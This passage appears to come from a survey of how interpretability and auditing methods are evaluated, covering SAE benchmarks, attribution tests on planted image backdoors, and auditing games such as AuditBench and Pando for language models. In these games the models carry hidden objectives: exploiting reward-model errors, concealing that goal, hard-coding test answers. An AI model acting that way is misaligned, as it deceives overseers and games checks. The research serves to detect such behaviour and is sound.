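Even the rankings may depend on how researchers train the SAEs. *Sanity Checks* also tested its four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. With 20 active latents, its average best cosine was 0.31, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, measured recovery differently, and trained their Matryoshka SAEs with a modified loss that revives unused latents.

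### What if features are not directions?

All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction and that an activation is the sum of its active features. Elhage and colleagues give reasons to expect this in real networks. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the feature is a direction. But *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that some features in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B need more than one dimension.

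For instance, a network could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, in which case no single direction would be the correct answer. An SAE might use seven latents, one for each day, and a test based on matching separate directions couldn't show whether they described the circle well.

If many features are like this, a high score on SynthSAEBench is weak evidence that an SAE will work on a language model. Low scores are still informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that because SAEs also fail when every feature is a direction by construction, features that aren't directions can't fully explain the failures of SAEs on language models. Such features could still make those failures worse. But Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find their multi-dimensional features, so a group of latents can be useful even if no single latent matches a feature.

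### Supervised dictionaries in a real model

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAEs on real activations from GPT-2 small during indirect object identification. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name the model should predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. They then computed a direction for each value of each attribute. If Ann is the name to predict, the direction is

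u_Ann = E[a | answer is Ann] − E[a],

the average activation over prompts with that answer minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three such directions.

To change the answer from Ann to Eve, they subtracted u_Ann and added u_Eve. They checked whether the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted the activation from a real prompt with Eve in Ann's place. These supervised dictionaries worked well and so set a standard for SAEs, which have to find their features without labels.

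To edit activations with the SAEs, Makelov and colleagues removed one latent and added another. Standard SAEs trained on prompts from the task reconstructed the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but edits made with them were markedly worse than edits made with the supervised dictionary. TopK and gated SAEs were competitive with the supervised dictionary. But Makelov and colleagues set TopK to three active latents, one for each attribute, which they could do only because they already understood the task. Edits were much worse when they fixed the decoder directions at random values, so this test can distinguish learned directions from fully random ones.

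Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs can miss a feature because another is slightly stronger. In one attention head, the name to predict and the repeated name have similar effects on the output, but the directions for the name to predict are a little longer. Across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs had a reasonably accurate latent (F1 of at least 0.5) for up to 85% of the names to predict but for at most 10% of the repeated names. When they weakened the directions for the name to predict, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. In the same head, the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two possible values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning.

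A supervised dictionary depends on which attributes researchers choose, whereas the true features of synthetic data are known. Makelov and colleagues took their attributes from the circuit that other researchers had reconstructed, and they acknowledge that many other choices are possible. They therefore let an SAE use different directions as long as its latents allow the same edits. This measures how well researchers can control the model with an SAE, which is related to recovery but less demanding.

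The results also depend on the SAE's training data. For indirect object identification, standard SAEs trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task. On a second task, predicting a later year, the SAEs were also trained on the task's prompts, and swapping two latents gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. On a third task, in a small model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on the same stories as the model, and changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised directions. Researchers studying an unfamiliar behaviour usually have only SAEs trained on general text, so the best results here probably overstate what they can expect.

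## Do attribution and visualisation methods find planted shortcuts and backdoors?

Two older families of interpretability methods explain a network more directly in terms of its inputs than sparse autoencoders do. Feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, score each pixel or word in an input by its importance to the output. Feature synthesis methods generate an image that makes the network respond strongly, to show people what it responds to. To test either kind, researchers plant a trigger, such as a sticker that makes a classifier label any photo "bullfrog", and check whether the method identifies the trigger.

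An attribution method can locate a trigger only if the trigger is in the input. An auditor of an unfamiliar model faces the harder task of discovering a trigger that nobody has seen.

### Planting the trigger

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve backdoors in a 1,000-class image classifier by altering its training data. For one, they pasted a smiley emoji into one in every 3,000 images and relabelled them "bullfrog". The classifier then labelled 95.8% of test images "bullfrog" when the emoji was added. Four of the triggers were patches like this one. Another four were styles, such as giving the whole image the texture of jaguar fur. For the last four, they relabelled photos that already contained a certain object, so photos containing a fork were labelled "cicada". These object triggers worked only 31 to 43% of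 the time.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label without being part of the task, such as a watermark that one hospital adds to its X-rays of cancer patients. A model trained on these X-rays could still ignore the watermark and learn to recognise the cancer, so Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, scramble the labels first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the original image contains no information about the new label. They then add the watermark to every image whose new label is positive. If a model now gets 95% of 200 test images right, it is almost certainly using the watermark.

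Such a model can also use the watermark's absence as evidence for the negative class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the empty corner as the correct attribution for images without a watermark.

### What an attribution score measures

The simplest score is the gradient of the output f with respect to each input value x_i. Gradient × input multiplies this by x_i. Integrated gradients, which EAP-IG adapts for circuit discovery, uses the average gradient between a baseline input b, such as a black image, and the actual input x:

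score_i = (x_i − b_i) × (average of ∂f/∂x_i between b and x).

Other methods change the input and observe the output. Occlusion covers one region of an image at a time. LIME hides random parts of the input and fits a linear model to the results. SHAP estimates each part's average contribution when it is added to different combinations of the other parts.

Any of these quantities can differ from what people mean by importance. For example, integrated gradients gives x a score of 0 for the model f(x) = 4x(1 − x) at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, because the output is 0 at both ends of the path. Yet lowering x to 0.5 would raise the output to 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this problem affects every method that is both complete (the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's output) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models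 are the sums of their scores). A score of zero from such a method doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

### Locating a trigger that is in the input

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested attribution methods for false positives. They pasted objects such as dogs into photos of scenes, then trained one classifier to identify the object and another to identify the scene. Removing the objects raised the scene classifier's accuracy slightly, to 95.5%, but reduced the object classifier's to chance. A good method should therefore attribute much more importance to the pasted object in the object classifier than in the scene classifier.

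GradCAM and TCAV showed the largest contrast. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, kept outlining the dog even when it hardly mattered.

Yang and Kim also adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the classifier's output. In over 80% of images, most methods still gave the dog much more credit than the scenery it covered. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. But the plain gradient had shown little contrast between the two classifiers, so the best method depends on the test.

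Zhou and colleagues tested whether attribution methods find a cue that a model has to use. They trained 100 classifiers to distinguish similar bird species, with scrambled labels and one of five planted cues, including watermarks, blur and changes in brightness. For the 70 classifiers that reached 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region of the cue, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map.

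They also tested attention weights, which some researchers read as importance scores. They randomly labelled beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A recurrent network with an attention layer was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. Most selected the articles almost perfectly, though some also picked decoy articles that carried no information.

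Bastings, Ebert and colleagues got better results on text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021). They planted three kinds of shortcut in three datasets: a single token that decides the label, a token that counts only if a second one is present, and a pair of tokens whose order decides the label. Models trained on these data were at least 99.7% accurate on texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The table shows what share of each method's top-ranked tokens belonged to the shortcut, averaged over the nine combinations of shortcut and dataset. BERT is an early transformer, and the LSTM is an older, recurrent type of network. The rows for LIME and integrated gradients use a setting that worked well for each model.

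| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Even the weak methods beat chance, since a random ranking of a 20-token sentence would put a single shortcut token first only 5% of the time. But the best method for BERT is one of the worst for the LSTM. Results also depend on small choices, such as how the researcher reduces a token's gradient to one number. Each token is a vector, so its gradient is a vector too. If the gradient is (3, −3), its length is about 4.2, but its mean is 0 because the two entries cancel. Cancellation like this probably explains why the mean does so badly.

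Attribution methods did less well against a simple baseline on images. Casper and colleagues applied 16 of them to photos containing the patch triggers and measured the correlation between each method's map and the patch's true position. The baseline was an edge detector, which does not use the classifier. Only occlusion consistently beat it, though five other methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, were modestly better on average.

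This measure penalises methods that highlight only a few pixels. The patches covered about 8% of the image. A map that marked a twentieth of the patch's pixels and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.21, though a person looking at it would find the trigger. But an edge detector also marks few pixels, so the penalty doesn't fully explain why some methods scored below one.

A map may also highlight a trigger that the model doesn't use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained one model to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays of hands and another to ignore it. They compared four methods' maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score near 0. The maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the model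 that didn't. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. TCAV was less prone to false alarms.

These studies used image classifiers and small text models, but work from 2026 on language models finds similar strengths and limits. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that integrated gradients picked out a trigger word clearly, but marked only a broad region when the trigger was a property of the whole input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applies gradient × activation scores to sparse autoencoder features in a model with a backdoor linked to French output. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. The paper therefore uses these scores as supporting evidence, alongside interventions.

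### Tracing a trigger to the training data

Other attribution methods rank training examples by their influence on an output. Backdoors can be used to test these methods too, because researchers know which examples they altered. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test in which 1% of the training images for a small classifier carried a trigger. A simple baseline, which ranks training images by how similar their activations are to those of the test image, did as well as the best methods at ranking the altered images.

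Similarity did worse in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), where a language model's trigger worked only in certain prompts and some harmless training examples also contained it. The similarity method selected about twice as many of these harmless examples as random choice would. The results also depended on which output the researchers chose to trace. TracIn compares the gradients of training examples with the gradient for the chosen output. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where a perfect ranking gets 1, it scored 0.481 when that output was the loss on the whole response and 0.872 when it was the model's score for the answer itself. Removing the 10% of examples ranked highest using the answer score cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

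These methods can help clean up a dataset after someone has seen the backdoor work, but they start from an output that the trigger has affected.

### Discovering a trigger nobody has shown

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only X-rays without it. An attribution map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the engineer could notice the problem only if the maps looked odd in some other way. For three of the four methods, the similarity between maps from the model that relied on the tag and maps from the normal model was only 0.35 to 0.39. This difference would be a warning sign only if maps from two normal models differed less, and even then the engineer wouldn't know to look for a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably detected the problem.

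They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about spurious cues gave the defective model a median rating of 3 if they saw explanations and 4 if they saw only its predictions. Only participants who had been warned and who used TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task.

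Feature synthesis is better suited to discovery because it doesn't need an image of the trigger. A typical method searches for a patch δ that maximises

E[ log p(target class | image with δ pasted in) ] − penalties,

where E is the average over many images and positions, and the penalties discourage noisy patterns. Some methods adjust the pixels of δ directly. Others adjust an image generator, so that the patch looks more like a real object. SNAFUE, one of two methods that Casper and colleagues introduced, searches a large collection of natural images for those that the classifier represents most like the synthetic patches.

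Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods on their twelve backdoors. They showed the resulting images to 1,000 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method revealed the style triggers. Using all nine methods together gave the best results, but not by a statistically significant margin.

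Finding unknown bugs would be harder in some ways, because the researchers gave each method the class that the trigger produced and let participants choose from a list. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find. But an answer scored as wrong in this test may point to a real weakness that nobody planted. In a separate experiment on 5,000 pairs of similar classes, SNAFUE found a natural image that fooled the classifier at least once for all but one pair.

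The same classifier contained four more object triggers, which the researchers kept secret for a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report how many each entry named:

| Entry | Secret triggers named | Compared with a clean network? |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 | No |
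| FEUD | 3 of 4 | No |
| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 | No |

Four of the five entries identified the chair trigger, even though it worked on only 17.6% of images. RFLA-Gen2 also beat the 49% record on the original test. None of the entries found the style triggers.

The comparison with a clean network probably helped because a classifier responds to many things besides the trigger. Images synthesised for "cicada" may show wings as well as forks, and a clean network would respond to the wings too. TextCAVs makes this comparison directly. A language model produces a long list of words related to the classes, and the method ranks them by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is to each concept than the clean network is. It can find a trigger only if a word on the list describes it. It also requires a clean network, which an auditor may not have.

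## Can auditors find a behaviour planted in a language model?

In the tests on image classifiers, the researchers gave each method the class that the trigger produced. An auditor of a language model may not know what the model does wrong, when it does it, or even whether it does anything wrong. Researchers practise for this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a language model and other people or AI agents try to identify it.

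### The 2025 blind auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of human auditors looked for a language model's hidden objective, which concerned reward models. When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, a reward model imitates the human raters by scoring the chatbot's responses. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

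The trainers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors that it had only read about. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. At first the model readily admitted this objective, so the trainers also taught it never to admit it.

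The auditing teams knew nothing about this training. They had different levels of access to the model, and three of the four received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was shown one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

Of the four teams, only the three with training data succeeded. These teams found the small part of the data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the list of errors or prompt the model to describe them as fully as it could.

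The teams catalogued odd responses and asked the model to rate its own personality (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the first words of its answers and had it continue. In some of these continuations, the model wrote that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

The best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and one researcher found the key documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a prompt describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward-model errors.

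The team could have found the documents without looking inside the model, although the SAE had seemed to reveal something the model was hiding. The prompt and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly, and Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar their meaning is to a query, worked equally well with the same prompt.

SAEs did better on a different problem, explaining why the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for text similar to the recipe returns other recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model wrote it were about reward-model errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is better evidence that SAEs can help, but it comes from a follow-up by researchers who already knew what behaviour had been planted.

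A single game with four teams is too little to estimate any tool's error rate. The team without the training data had different members from the other teams, so its failure is only suggestive evidence that the data made the difference. Anthropic also points out that there might be no small subset of a real model's training data that explains what is wrong with the model.

### How AuditBench works

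People can audit a model only once, because afterwards they know which behaviour was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of earlier ones. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model, each in four ways, producing 56 models. Some behaviours, such as always flattering the user, are obvious in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback when the user is an Anthropic researcher, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

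The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on either transcripts or documents. The transcripts were 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The documents were 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, had shown the behaviour. The auditors' prompts to the trained model later included a statement that it was PRISM-4.

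Many of the models would describe their planted behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. The researchers therefore collected such confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the admissions, and continued training in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the rewritten responses as examples to imitate. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) also used the original confessions as examples to avoid, and it reduced confessions further. The results below come from the paper's current version, for which they corrected a fault in the KTO data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

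The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations, it can set the target model's system prompt and hold conversations of several turns with it. In 12 of them, it also has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them matches the planted one. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every target model.

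Seven of the tools are black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs:

- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without any chat format.
- Petri, an automated auditing system, provides 50 test conversations and summaries of them.
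- Scaffolded versions of the first three use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, run them all and return the results. The agent can give a hint about what to try.

The other five are white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations. SAEs and the logit lens each return a filtered list of readings from 50 fixed prompts. The logit lens converts activations from an intermediate layer into next-token predictions, as if that layer were the last. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words. The two steering tools add a direction to the activations while the model answers. One direction is meant to make the model more honest, and the other imitates the effect of prefilling a confession.

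### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| The other four white-box tools (average) | about 38–39% |

The last row is calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues report for groups of models. Activation oracles and prefill steering were the strongest of these four tools, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit.

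The scaffolded tools' advantage came mainly from models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with supervised confession training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Given its overall rate of 58.0%, it must have averaged about 31% on models trained on transcripts. It probably worked better on the document-trained models because text completion has a model continue a document, and those models learned about their behaviour from documents.

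White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, those trained on documents with supervised confession training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on transcripts with the same confession training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models trained with KTO, white-box tools lowered the rate by about 3.5 points when the training data was documents and 3.8 points when it was transcripts. Black-box tools also helped little on the hardest models, those trained on transcripts with KTO. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 lowered the agent's success rate.

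Some individual gains were much larger. One model expresses scepticism about proposals to regulate AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the version trained on documents with supervised confession training, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because the active features included AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. The researchers also used this model, along with 11 others, to tune their tools, including the SAE filter, so the SAE result may be somewhat inflated.

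User sampling worked better on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When made to write the user's messages, the model often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated different people. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while no white-box tool helped.

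These comparisons show which tools helped this agent, but they don't fairly compare black-box and white-box access. A scaffolded tool can try 100 new inputs on a topic the agent suggests, while the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools always return readings from the same 50 prompts. AuditBench also has no scaffolded version of ordinary chat. Some of the best tools' advantage could therefore come from having a second model write many good prompts, rather than from their sampling techniques.

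### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested their tools without an investigator agent. They ran each tool on a standard set of inputs and asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether the output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on this test without improving the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three reasons for it.

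First, the agent often neglected a useful tool. It left unscaffolded text completion unused in two thirds of the runs that provided it. In models trained on documents, the agent reliably found some behaviours with scaffolded text completion, but found them in only about 15% of runs with the unscaffolded version. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying words that the model would probably have written anyway.

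Second, a tool could mislead the agent. Most of Petri's test conversations concern opportunities for sabotage, but few of the planted behaviours involve sabotage. After reading the summaries, the agent asked the model only about a third as many questions as it did without Petri, and in half of the runs those questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The agent identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help with a model that defers to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41. Honesty steering was more harmful because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had planted.

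Third, evidence for a behaviour is easier to recognise when you already know what the behaviour is. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. SAEs showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The agent could also misinterpret black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent interpreted this as sycophancy.

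### Comparing a model with its original

All the AuditBench tools examine only the target model. If auditors also have the model it was fine-tuned from, they can compare the two models to look for what changed, which is called model diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) applies two such methods to AuditBench.

The first, SVD rank truncation, works on the weights. For each weight matrix, let ΔW be the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this difference as a sum of simple matrices,

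ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

ordered from the largest singular value, σ₁, to the smallest. The method keeps only the first term, adds it to the original weights and questions the resulting model.

This could work because a few terms account for most of the change. *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, a forum post about the method, measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1. In the AuditBench model that the post plots, most of the matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The post's hypothesis is that the first term contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training not to confess. Dropping the weaker terms would then leave a model that has the behaviour and talks about it. The post calls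 this speculative and does not test it directly.

To audit a truncated model, the method gives it 15 general prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 then reads the answers and makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It guessed correctly for 85–98% of the models trained on documents but 18–38% of those trained on transcripts. This fits the idea that truncation undoes the confession training, since models trained on transcripts seldom confessed in the first place.

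The higher figures are similar to or better than the best AuditBench results, but they are not directly comparable because the investigators differ (GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and the post's plots show a version of the benchmark built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. The method also requires the original model. It did poorly on the model from the 2025 game, perhaps because that model has many planted behaviours rather than one. GPT-5 identified none of the 52 reward-model errors with one term, but with three terms it identified three errors and began to suspect reward models.

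The second method, adversarial decoding, changes how the model chooses its next token. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes the general technique, in which the auditor amplifies the difference between two models' scores for each token. A simple version is

amplified score = s_tuned + α(s_tuned − s_original),

where α sets the strength. Suppose both models give a harmless word a score of 5, while a word linked to the planted behaviour scores 0 in the original and 2 in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model will usually choose the harmless word. With α = 2, however, the harmless word stays at 5 and the other rises to 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, so the auditor sees a word that would otherwise rarely appear.

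*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that adversarial decoding performs as well as SVD rank truncation. Adversarial decoding can also work without the original model by comparing the target with a reference given a safety prompt. It needs token scores but not weights or activations, so here too black-box access was about as useful as white-box access.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

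If an auditor using an SAE discovers a hidden rule that the model would have revealed when asked, it would be a mistake to credit the SAE. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. They argue that it affects AuditBench, which does not control what the models say about themselves or limit how many questions the auditing agent can ask. Their benchmark, Pando, controls both.

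Pando consists of the 720 decision-tree models described earlier, which answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about a few input fields. The scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. The researchers trained a third of the models to give the true rule as their reason, a third to give a false rule based on other fields, and a third to give no reason.

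The auditor sees the model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and has to predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples, plus the output of one tool on the same inputs, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to the new inputs. Everything except the tool's output is the same for each method, so the auditor can't ask follow-up questions or choose better examples.

The table gives accuracy on the new inputs. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about two points either way.

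| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

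Asking the models was the best method when they gave true explanations, but it was worse than using the examples alone when they gave false ones. The gradient method measures how strongly each field's tokens affect the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". RelP is a variant that calculates the gradient differently. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, these two methods added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain.

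The task is hard partly because ten examples reveal little about a complicated rule. A tree that tests four fields has 16 possible paths, and ten examples can cover at most ten of them. For these trees, RelP reached only 60.8% without explanations, compared with 57.2% for the examples alone. It was much better than the examples alone at identifying which fields the rule used, with an F1 score of 56.7% compared with 34.0%. Even with the right fields, an auditor still has to work out which thresholds the rule applies to them.

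### What the tools were measuring

To find out why most tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' outputs without the auditor. They used each tool's output on 80 models to score the five two-valued fields in the car scenario, such as brand and colour. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores came from which field was scored, its value, and whether the model's rule used it.

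For example, a tool might score brand at 5 and colour at 1 in every model. The choice of field would then explain all the variation in the scores, and an auditor could learn nothing about a model's rule from them. A useful tool would score a field high in models whose rule uses it and low in the others.

| Tool | Variation explained by which field it is | Added by the field's value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
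|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features, ranked by activity and rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens and the first SAE method mostly reflect what is in the input. If the input mentions a brand, features about brands become active whether or not the brand affects the answer. The gradient methods measure the effect on the answer, which is what the auditor needs to know. When the researchers used the scores to separate fields in the rule from other fields, the gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while the SAE scores were at chance, about 0.5.

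The second SAE method avoids the bias towards particular fields, but its output contains almost no information about the rule. The auditor therefore probably didn't cause the method's failure in the main test. The analysis leaves out circuit tracing, whose output the researchers had to filter and cut to about 200,000 tokens before GPT-5.1 could read it. For that method, we can't tell whether the output lacked the right information or GPT-5.1 failed to find it.

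Using the existing tools better helped only slightly. Zhong and colleagues gave a coding agent about 25 hours to improve the auditor, and it tried 78 versions. The best version reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP.

### How much can a tool add?

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the benefit of any tool. Let D be the examples the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then

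0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output adds to what the auditor could already work out about the answer. It is in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the output adds nothing, the right-hand side is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy. If it adds 0.02 nats, the tool can improve accuracy by at most √(0.5 × 0.02) = √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

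A tool can almost reach this limit. Suppose the auditor thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the best guess is right half the time. The tool's output then moves the probability of "yes" to 60% or 40%, equally often. The auditor can now be right 60% of the time, a gain of 10 points. The information in the output is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.0201 nats,

for which the bound allows a gain of 10.03 points.

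The same kind of information can also fail to improve accuracy. If the probability of "yes" starts at 80% and the tool moves it to 90% or 70%, the best guess is still "yes", so accuracy stays at 80% even though the output contains about 0.032 nats of information about the answer. A method that doesn't improve Pando's accuracy may therefore still reveal something about the answers, which is one reason to also examine the method's output directly.

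The proof follows the same reasoning as these examples. The best possible accuracy depends only on how far the probability of "yes" is from 50%, so a tool can raise accuracy by at most the average amount it shifts that probability. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits this average shift in terms of the information gained.

The bound applies to the best possible predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. Pando includes a simple program that assumes the rule is a decision tree, searches for trees consistent with the ten examples, and takes a majority vote among them. Without access to the model's internals or explanations, it scored 77.1% on models with no explanation and 78.5% on those with false ones. An auditor with the plain gradient did about as well, scoring 77.9% and 77.6%. Some of the gain from gradients could therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 use the examples better, rather than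 from information that the examples lack.

### Readouts and investigators

Pando measures how well a tool's scores separate relevant fields from irrelevant ones, which calibrates the readout, meaning the tool's output on its own. An AUROC of 0.5 means the SAE scores used there separate the two no better than chance, whoever reads them. Pando's accuracy figures calibrate a readout together with a fixed procedure for interpreting it.

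AuditBench's success rates depend even more on the investigator, because the agent decides what to ask, when to use a tool and what to believe. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games as measuring a tool by its uplift, the improvement it gives to an investigator. This measure suits someone choosing tools for an audit, but a better agent could change the results even if the tools stayed the same. Results from the agent that ignored text completion in two thirds of its runs are poor evidence of how useful text completion is. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

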